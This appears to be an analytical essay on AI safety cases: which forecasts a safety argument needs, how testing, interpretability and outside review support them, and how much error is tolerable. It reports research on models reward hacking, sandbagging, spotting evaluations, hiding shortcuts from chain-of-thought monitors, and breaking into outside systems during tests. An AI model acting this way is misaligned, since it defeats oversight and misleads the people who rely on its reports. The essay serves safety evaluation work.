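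The rule itself can also be defended for some kinds of decision. *Predictive economics* (2025) argues that tasks such as credit scoring, university admissions and choosing whom to audit are "inherently predictive", so a pattern in the data can guide them even when nobody can fully explain it. A bank that makes thousands of loans a year soon learns which borrowers repay. It can keep testing its formula against new borrowers and replace it when it gets worse, and a single mistake costs little. The defence is convincing under those conditions, but it weakens if applicants learn the formula and change their behaviour to suit it, which is the same problem as with the Phillips curve.

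A mechanic can be wrong about an engine, and a plausible explanation may only make people more confident in a bad forecast. Friedman also distrusted explanations because, he argued, the observed facts are finite, so if one hypothesis fits them, infinitely many others do too. He concluded that choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well must be partly arbitrary, although scientists could prefer the simpler one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects that nobody has made this preference for simplicity precise.

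A safety case can't rely on taste to choose between hypotheses that fit the same test results. If a model behaves well in every test, it may have no tendency to deceive, or it may have one but behave well whenever it suspects a test. These hypotheses lead to opposite predictions about what will happen after release, so some evidence could distinguish them. More of the same tests won't provide that evidence, so the developer has to look for it elsewhere.

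### When test results are enough

Testing a model's abilities and behaviour is like road-testing a car, while studying its internal workings, or the causes that shaped it in training, is like opening the hood.

The best argument for relying on test results is that some dangers require abilities that a model either has or lacks. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* is about scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues goals that its developer does not share. It tests whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and whether it can reason its way around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in real use, and it applies this inability argument to what were then the latest Gemini models. The argument doesn't require the developer to know what goals the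 model has or how it computes its answers.

Even this argument makes a causal assumption, that a model can't scheme without these abilities. It also stops working as models improve. By October 2026, Google could not rule out that its Gemini 4 Argon model, without mitigations, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, according to the safety report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The developer of a model like that can no longer rely on the model's inability to scheme and has to predict what it will do.

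Testers can also measure behaviour. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has a benchmark for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, while several other companies' models were above 10%. These rates should predict well how the models handle similar tasks. But Gray Swan goes further and concludes that cheating on small tasks points to worse problems where the stakes are higher.

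Whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves more broadly seems to depend on how it learned to cheat. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, for example suggesting that a bored user try taking expired medicines. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find, where cheating was often rewarded. It cheated readily on anything that looked like a graded task. Otherwise it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, they could get it to do such things.

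A model with a high cheating rate could be dangerous everywhere or mainly when a grader is visible. Both teams discovered this by running more tests, without looking inside the network, which counts in favour of behavioural testing. But Qi and colleagues had a good reason to try adding a grader because they knew what the training had rewarded.

An AI model, unlike a car, may also recognize that it is being tested. In a November 2026 study by OpenAI, which Exame describes in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If this suspicion changes a model's behavior, a good test result will overstate how well the model behaves in real use.

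### Why safety decisions might need understanding

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view from Friedman. They hold that nobody can justify deploying a frontier model, or deciding not to, without enough understanding. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming less true because companies are rushing to release models and AI tools can now produce a coherent document that no human has really understood.

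Their remedy is to make understanding something an auditor can check. The people responsible write down how the argument fits together, what evidence it rests on, where it simplifies, and whether it agrees with outside sources. The decision maker then makes a personal statement, with evidence that they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. In the statement, they must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

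Barrett and colleagues applied this to an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write code for them. They examined the risk that the agent might be scheming. One claim in RobotCorp's safety case concerns taking the agent down, and they raise several challenges to it about timing. Staff may take too long to respond after they detect a problem, the agent's capabilities may grow while the claim is in force, and the bad code may already be in robots that customers have bought. Someone who understood the whole arrangement could foresee these problems, but a test score for the agent would not reveal them.

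There is still little evidence for the method. Barrett and colleagues worked through their scenarios using role-based analysis and found that this improved both the system's design and the argument. They have not yet given real decision makers the tests of understanding, so it is not known whether people who pass them make better decisions.

The paper's requirement also differs slightly from what Hausman's mechanic provides. The decision maker has to understand the system in its setting, which need not include how the network computes its answers. A manager who knows nothing about an agent's internals might still understand that it can't reach the robots' brakes because no connection exists. The paper is therefore a stronger argument for understanding the safety case than for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

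Barrett and colleagues also accept some false assumptions. They borrow the idea of "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision, and find them at every level of uncertainty. Friedman would have approved of using such simplifications, but Barrett and colleagues want the developer to search for them and show that each one is harmless for the decision at hand. Friedman's rule makes this unnecessary.

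Suppose a coding agent makes a serious error in one task out of 1,000, and a safety case assumes that the errors are independent. Over 10,000 tasks, the company should expect about ten errors, whether or not the assumption is true. A case that depends only on this average can safely assume independence even if the assumption is false. But if the errors have a common cause, such as one misleading instruction, all ten could happen in the same afternoon. A case that depends on engineers having time to fix each error before the next one would then fail, even though the forecast of ten errors was correct.

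### What can a look inside predict?

The easiest way to look for a model's reasons is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers. This text is useful evidence, but it is another output of the model, not its internal workings. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Researchers disagree about how bad this is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model citing it, and that many of these explanations are faithful by other measures.

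Reading a model's reasoning can even make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by another OpenAI model. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result, but the reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for each violation. In other studies, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

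Developers also have tools that read the network's internal activity. Mowshowitz lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards that Google runs while Gemini 4 Argon is in use. A probe is typically a small classifier that engineers train to recognise a pattern of activity, such as one that tends to accompany a harmful answer. It can help predict the answer the model is giving now, but predicting what next month's model will do is much harder, because further training may change the pattern or what it means.

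Other researchers study the training process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common in a model. The researchers checked it across several training set-ups. If it also holds for the largest models, a developer could estimate before a run whether it would make a model more or less likely to cheat, and change the run if it would make cheating more likely.

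These methods can therefore detect some things a model is doing and explain some of the changes that training causes. But nobody can yet use them to inspect a trained network and predict how it will behave in an untested setting.

### Google's training penalty

Google published a clear example of a misleading success in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

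During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. A forecast that the penalty would cut their frequency by more than half would have been correct. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table uses hypothetical counts to show how much these measures differ, because Google did not report actual ones. It assumes that the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts.

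| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Shortcuts the model does not mention | 11 | 46 | up about 310% |

A developer who counted hacking-related words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half. A developer whose monitor caught every shortcut that the model mentioned would see slightly fewer alarms than before. Meanwhile, the number of shortcuts that got past the monitor would have quadrupled. (The words can fall much faster than the mentions, for instance if the model refers to a shortcut once where it used to discuss it at length.)

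This probably happened because a model can avoid this kind of penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and writing less doesn't hurt its performance on the task. Google had some evidence for this from a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

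As long as nobody interferes with a model's reasoning, how much it talks about shortcuts is a reasonable guide to how many it takes. Once training penalises such talk, the relationship breaks down, as the Phillips curve did. Testing the relationship before the penalty was introduced would have given no warning, but someone who knew how the penalty worked could have predicted the direction of the change, if not its size. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same effect nineteen months earlier. When OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intentions. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, to preserve their usefulness.

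The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the figures may not hold for a large model. The direction of the effect is better supported, since two companies have found it independently.

### What a safety argument asks of a forecast

Whether Google's result would invalidate a safety case depends on what the case relies on. If a developer argues that its monitor will detect at least 80% of shortcuts because the model mentions them, the argument fails, because the share mentioned fell from 88.8% at the start of the run to 63.6% at the end. It fails even though the forecast about hacking-related words was accurate. If the developer relies instead on a separate program that checks every finished solution without reading the reasoning, and that program catches silent shortcuts as reliably as the others, the shift towards silence doesn't affect the case. The developer would still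 have to address the 26% rise.

Narrow success can therefore be insufficient for a safety case, but it can also be more than the case needs. In the earlier hacking test example, the developer predicted a median score of 28% for July, and its safety case required the score to stay below 50%. If the score turns out to be 40%, the central forecast was poor by its own standard, but the prediction the case depended on was right.

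Total predictive success would be enough to support a safety case, since a hypothesis that is right about everything it implies is right about whatever the case relies on. But hardly any useful hypothesis achieves it, and most of the predictions it would have to get right have no bearing on safety. For example, a developer might assume that every attacker is as skilled as the best one. A survey of attackers would immediately show that this is false, but in most cases the error only makes the developer more cautious.

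The required predictions in a safety argument are the ones that must be right for the argument to support its conclusion. Some may be about what the forecaster set out to predict, but others may be hidden among the argument's assumptions, so a reviewer has to read the argument to find them.

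## Which predictions a safety argument needs to be right

A safety case can contain dozens of predictions, and most of them could turn out wrong without weakening its conclusion. The required predictions are those that must be true for the argument to support its conclusion. To find them, a reviewer can suppose that a prediction is false, keep the rest of the argument unchanged, and check whether the conclusion still has support.

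In the hacking example, the argument depends on the prediction that the model will score below 50% until July. If the model scores 60%, the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

A score of 60% would remove the developer's reason for expecting no serious attack before July. It wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous, because there might still be no serious attack by then, perhaps because nobody with access to the model wants to mount one.

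A reviewer who assumes one prediction is wrong often can't keep the rest of the argument unchanged, because predictions tend to fail together. The model is most likely to reach 60% if AI is progressing faster than the developer thought, and in that case any other estimate that assumed slow progress is probably wrong too. The reviewer should therefore identify the most likely way for the prediction to fail and drop whatever else would fail with it.

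### Backup arguments

A safety case doesn't need a prediction to be right if the developer has another argument for the same conclusion. In the hacking example, the developer might add filters that refuse requests for help with attacks, and show that they would stop attackers even if the model scored 80%. The case would then fail only if the score exceeded 50% and the filters also failed.

Even an entire report can be unnecessary to a safety argument. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 and described it as "not currently load-bearing". The company had already determined that the model was below the capability threshold at which it expected to need such a report. If it was right about that, the model would have met Anthropic's policy even if every claim about sabotage had been wrong.

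Backup arguments help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If the score prediction and the filters each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. If instead there is a 5% chance that a common cause defeats both, and their other failures are independent, the chance of losing both rises to about 5.3%, even though each still has a 10% chance of failing.

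The common cause may be an unstated assumption. For example, the developer might have tested its filters in January by having the model write attacks on them. If the model improves much faster than expected, it will pass 50%, and attackers will also be able to use it to write better attacks than those in the January test. Both arguments assumed slow progress, so the filters are least reliable when the developer needs them. The safety case therefore does require the prediction of slow progress to be right.

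### What required predictions are about

Most required predictions in AI safety cases concern one of six subjects. The examples in the table are invented.

| Subject | Example of a required prediction | The dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's best performance when fully drawn out | No user can get the current model past 50% on the hacking tasks | Estimating the performance too low |
| Growth before the next test | No update before July will add more than 30 points | Expecting growth to be too slow |
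| What the harm takes | Nobody can black out the grid without finding an unknown flaw in its software | Setting the requirement too high |
| Behaviour outside the tests | The model will be as honest in real work as it was in the tests | Expecting too much good behaviour |
| The working of safeguards | Staff will shut down a misbehaving agent within ten minutes | Expecting the safeguards to work too well |
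| The surroundings | The computers used for testing have no connection to the internet | Assuming too much isolation |

The entry on best performance is a prediction even though it concerns a model that already exists, because a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A safety case that relied on the 5% figure would have failed even though the model had not changed.

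Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. This matters less when the danger is misuse, because testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers can, and they may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training. It matters more when the danger is the model itself, which might use abilities that no human has found a way to draw out.

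Predictions about what is needed to cause harm are easy to overlook because they often look like definitions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument for cyberattacks that starts from the "easiest" ways to cause harm. One is for a technical novice to use the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, the developer doesn't have to examine the harder ones. This saves a great deal of work, but the developer has to be right about which attacks are easiest, and some that are hard for people may be easy for a model.

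The template handles unfamiliar attacks differently, because nobody can list them in advance. The developer commits to watching for new kinds of attack after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and responding effectively. The safety case then depends on predicting how quickly the developer will notice and act, rather than what attackers will invent. The developer can often predict this more reliably, since it knows more about its own staff than about attackers. This approach doesn't work for a model with published weights.

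*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that the template places this evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting them. The objection is fair, because good monitoring is a reason to think that the developer would discover a new attack, not that there will be none. An argument connecting the evidence to the claim would have to include the prediction that the developer can respond before the attack does serious damage.

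The dangerous errors in the table are all forms of optimism. To avoid them, a cautious developer should estimate a model's ability to cause harm on the high side and its ability to detect harm on the low side. The low estimate matters when one model monitors another, because the safety argument then relies on the monitor to spot trouble, and overestimating its ability is the dangerous error. If the same model does the work and checks it, the developer needs both estimates.

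### DeepMind's inability case

Google DeepMind's paper on stealth and situational awareness, which the previous section introduced, applies an inability argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its conclusion is that the model could not cause severe harm within the company even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
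2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here means evading human oversight, and situational awareness means knowing and using facts about one's own situation. As evidence for the second part, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges.

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, the developer only has to be right that the model can't hide what it does or that it doesn't understand its situation. The safety argument still holds if one of these predictions is wrong, as long as the other is right.

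The first part, that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, has no similar backup. If severe harm requires only stealth, the situational awareness tests are irrelevant and the safety case depends entirely on five stealth challenges. If it requires neither ability, the model could have failed every challenge and still been dangerous.

DeepMind defended the requirement for stealth by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to do the same. This comparison requires two more predictions to be right: that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and that models will be overseen at least as well as people are.

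### What the outside reviewers found

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, with little involvement from DeepMind. Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues describe the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, then challenged it by listing "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not follow from the evidence for it.

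People have caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without being especially stealthy. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In each case, a single change that had passed the company's usual controls caused the damage.

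The examples are imperfect. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's paper is mainly about a model that deliberately deceives people. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm. They had to choose a minimum themselves because the paper doesn't define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind describes severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and the company could reasonably argue that even the CrowdStrike outage falls short of that.

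The CrowdStrike incident is still evidence against the premise about oversight. If an honest engineer can get a disastrous update past the usual checks, a malicious model could submit the same update. The model might need stealth to avoid being shut down afterwards, but the harm would already be done. A defender of DeepMind's case would have to explain why this attack wouldn't work on Google's systems, for instance because engineers release updates to a few machines at a time.

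Some of the reviewers' other scenarios require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that was mistakenly given a powerful account and open internet access. The agent finds passwords and sends them outside the company. It would have to be good at hacking and long-term planning, but the researcher has already removed the obstacles that the other two abilities would help it overcome. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

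The reviewers also found that the two chances of being right in the second part of DeepMind's argument were not independent. A model might do badly on the stealth challenges because the testers didn't draw out its full ability, or because it was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Either explanation would apply equally to poor results on the situational awareness challenges. DeepMind had listed these problems under both branches of its argument but took no measures against sandbagging.

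The reviewers recommended requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. This would help if severe harm required only one of them, or if the model's surroundings supplied the other. For example, a company's instructions to an agent, the agent's stored notes and its search results may give it all the information about its situation that it couldn't have worked out alone. But the stricter rule gives much less protection against sandbagging, because a model that hides one ability can also hide the other.

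The number of tests also overstates how much evidence there was. Nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges depended on whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't reliably do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

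It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on this case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be harsh if it was a research exercise. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the premise that a model needs basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of top humans to cause severe harm. It described this approach to misalignment as exploratory and did not tie the test results to any rule about acceptable risk.

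Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, adds a lower level of concern. A model reaches it when it is so situationally aware, and so able to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google uses this level for significant harm and higher ones for severe harm, so it keeps the original premise. But it no longer waits for a model to match the stealthiest humans before assessing the risk that the model is misaligned.

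### Until the next test

The reviewers were also concerned about how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind said it covered "immediate successors" to the tested models within four months, but didn't specify any measurable sign that the case had lapsed sooner. Meanwhile, Google was working to improve several abilities that the case relied on the models lacking. An agent that understands its situation and plans creatively is more useful to customers but also better equipped to scheme.

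Other developers make similar claims about models they haven't built yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment to apply to future models within a specified scope. (METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and reviews developers' risk claims.) *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that engineers in older safety-critical industries revise a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired.

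For the dangers in its safety framework, Google sets alert thresholds, which are levels of performance well below the critical levels at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. In the hacking example, where the critical level is 50%, the developer might set an alert threshold at 35%. The developer must then be right that no model will gain more than 15 points between one round of tests and the next.

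Google calls this an assumption of approximate continuity. It can fail because progress speeds up or because the tests are too far apart. It can also fail because the developer misjudges the distance between the two levels, even if it predicts the growth in test scores correctly.

Events in 2025 show how quickly the gap between an alert threshold and a critical level can shrink. In its May model card, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so it planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards. For the other dangers, Google was confident that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach critical levels. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a version built for harder reasoning, is dated 1 August, twelve weeks after the May update. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Deep Think reached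 the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but further analysis confirmed that it had not.

The May prediction was therefore right, as far as anyone knows. But Google had intended the gap between the thresholds to give a clear warning, and for a while it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed both. Google tested Deep Think separately, so that model's release didn't depend on the prediction. A developer that had skipped those tests would have been relying on a margin that was nearly or entirely gone.

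Google has since changed the thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach the alert threshold for these weapons under the revised framework, which Google says is better calibrated to real-world harm. The change may well be an improvement, but it means a prediction can come true because Google moved the threshold. A reviewer should check that the forecast and the safety case use the same version of the framework. The 2026 framework also allows Google to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

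Even applying a model's test results to the released version can involve a prediction. Google ran its full weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than the one it released. Before release, it checked that the later version was not materially more capable, using general capability tests and some limited additional ones. If that check had been wrong, the full results would not have applied to the released model.

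### "Declare and Justify"

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had set out the weak points of this method before Google applied it to Gemini 2.5. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, considered developers who look for "precursor" capabilities, which should appear in a model before the dangerous ones do. For tests of an existing model, they listed three assumptions: that the developer has considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good guide to the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Forecasting what future models will be able to do takes seven:

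1. The developer has thought of every threat that matters for the next models.
2. The tests are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
3. A model cannot gain the dangerous capabilities without the precursors.
4. The testers draw out the precursor capabilities fully.
5. The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for the developer to catch the precursor in time.
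6. The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
7. The forecasts based on the tests are accurate enough.

Accurate forecasting is only the last of these. A developer could predict every test score and still miss a danger that doesn't depend on any of the tested abilities. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case later made this argument about stealth.

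Barnett and Thiergart considered some assumptions easier to justify than others. Developers might be able to track what makes their models more capable, and a model will presumably learn basic programming before it can write code with a well-hidden back door. But there was no general method for showing that one capability must come before another, and a precursor could appear at the same time as the dangerous capability if both had the same cause. Forecasters might earn trust through a good track record, but no such records existed in 2024, and models might become dangerous before there had been many generations on which to build one.

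Not every safety case needs all seven assumptions. If a developer fully tests each finished model before releasing it, a surprising jump in the model's ability to help attackers should show up in those tests, and the developer can hold the model back. The release decision then doesn't depend on predicting the width of the gap, although the tests still have to be good. The decision to train the model does depend on that prediction, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or while staff were using it.

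Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to independent experts. For high-risk systems, they proposed stopping development unless the assumptions were very likely to hold. Since they believed developers could not yet justify several of these assumptions, the rule would probably have stopped such work at once. Someone who rejects that consequence could still accept the demand for a published list, since a reviewer can't apply the test for required predictions to unstated assumptions.

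### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

A developer can also reach the right conclusion on evidence that doesn't support it. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

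Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research would serve as an early indicator for other fields. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

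The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers a 45% chance as well as a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even a unanimous result could therefore support only the claim that each employee put the chance below 50%, which is far from "very low".

Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but warned that following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. The survey's wording might also have biased it, since the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

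Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found in its original review that one participant had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the point from its updated review.

The argument also needed two predictions about what the harm would require. The first was that AI research would be automated early enough to warn of danger in other fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of experts in each field. The second was that the danger would come only with full automation of AI research. METR disagreed, because AI progress could speed up enormously if models ran and analysed all the experiments while humans still chose the direction of research.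 Anthropic, like DeepMind, may have overestimated what harm requires.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's original report. This included METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, such as estimates of how long a task it could complete, and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

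Whether a prediction is true depends on what the model can do, but a decision maker can't yet check a prediction about the coming months. They have to rely on how well the developer's knowledge supports it. The months of public use are now good evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came too late to support the decision to release it. If Anthropic had used the same survey for a more capable model, and its employees had put the chance of replacement at 40%, the survey would have given the same reassuring result.

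METR's review also has limits, because Anthropic supplied some of the evidence privately and could have vetoed publication, though it did not veto or remove anything. Still, METR identified specific faults that Anthropic could fix, for example by adding a "less than 1%" option to the survey.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not. He also complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report without changing its conclusions. Keeping a conclusion can be legitimate if the objection concerns only a prediction that the conclusion doesn't depend on, but the developer then has to show what does support it.

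## How much forecast error a safety argument can tolerate

A safety case can tolerate some error in the predictions it depends on, provided the argument leaves room for it. How much error is tolerable depends on what the developer is deciding, how much margin it has kept, how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how much is known about the forecaster's reliability. A reviewer can roughly estimate all of these.

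### Errors that change the decision

Suppose a developer could delay a release by a month to add safeguards. The delay would cost €1 million and prevent an attack that would otherwise cost €1 billion. If the probability of the attack is p, the delay saves p × €1 billion on average, so it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.001. This is the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss.

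Suppose the true probability is 0.02 and the forecaster says 0.2. The forecast is ten times too high, but the developer should delay either way, so the error doesn't affect the decision. If the true probability is 0.002 and the forecaster says 0.0005, the forecast is only four times too low, but the developer will release the model when it should delay, saving €1 million but taking on an expected loss of €2 million.

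The tolerable error is therefore the distance between the forecast and the ratio of cost to loss. A forecast of 0.0002 could be too low by a factor of nearly five without changing the decision, while a forecast of 0.0009 could be only slightly too low. Forecast errors are more likely to change the decision when the true probability is close to the ratio, but those wrong decisions cost little. If the true probability is 0.0011 and the forecast is 0.0009, the wrong decision costs €100,000 on average.

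A developer that delays needlessly loses at most €1 million, but one that releases wrongly could lose €1 billion. When the losses differ this much, forecasts that are too low deserve much more attention than those that are too high.

Someone has to choose the ratio, and better forecasting won't correct a bad choice. If the safeguards would stop only half of such attacks, the developer should delay when the probability is above 0.002. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss and considers only its own losses, it will delay only if the probability is above 0.01, so it would release the model even with a perfectly accurate forecast of 0.002. This is a good reason for a regulator, or at least someone outside the product team, to set the maximum risk in the safety case's objective.

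### How wide the margin must be

Developers forecast capabilities more often than harms. For example, an agent might have a two-hour time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) when the capability threshold is 32 hours, four doublings away. The developer expects one and a half doublings before the next test, which would bring the agent to about 5 hours 40 minutes, two and a half doublings short of the threshold.

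Whether the gap is wide enough depends on how far the developer's forecasts tend to miss. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of crossing the threshold stays within a chosen limit as long as

threshold − median forecast ≥ z × standard deviation of the forecast

The standard deviation measures the typical size of the errors, and z increases as the limit gets stricter. If the standard deviation is one doubling, the gap is 2.5 standard deviations wide and the chance of crossing is 0.6%. If it is one and a half doublings, the gap is 1.67 standard deviations wide and the chance rises to 4.8%. The median forecast is the same in both cases, so comparing only the medians would not reveal that one developer's risk is eight times the other's.

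The table turns the formula round, to give the largest standard deviation that a gap of 2.5 doublings can absorb.

| Acceptable chance of crossing | z | Largest tolerable standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.5 doublings |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.1 doublings |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.8 doublings |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.7 doublings |

The standard deviation has to account for error in the developer's estimate of the threshold as well as in its forecast of growth. If these errors are independent, with standard deviations of about 1.1 doublings for the threshold and one doubling for growth, the combined standard deviation is about 1.5 doublings (the square root of the sum of the squares). A developer that treats its threshold as exact would then report a risk of 0.6% when it should report nearly 5%.

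The developer also has to estimate the standard deviation from past errors, of which there may be very few. If it estimates a standard deviation of one doubling from six errors, the chance of crossing rises from 0.6% to 2.3%, because six errors could easily understate the spread.

The table may also overstate how much a more accurate forecast improves safety. Halving the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.75 cuts the chance of crossing from about 5% to 0.04%, but only if very large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies. They are more common in fat-tailed distributions, such as Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. At 2.5 standard deviations, this distribution gives a 1.1% chance of crossing, compared with 0.6% under the normal distribution. At five standard deviations, it gives about 1 in 620, compared with 1 in 3.5 million. Doubling the gap therefore reduces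 the chance of crossing by a factor of about 20,000 under the normal distribution, but only about seven under the t-distribution.

Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of an error at least k standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + k²), whatever the shape of the distribution. For k = 2.5, that limit is 14%. This is too pessimistic for most purposes, but it shows how much the 0.6% figure depends on assuming a bell curve.

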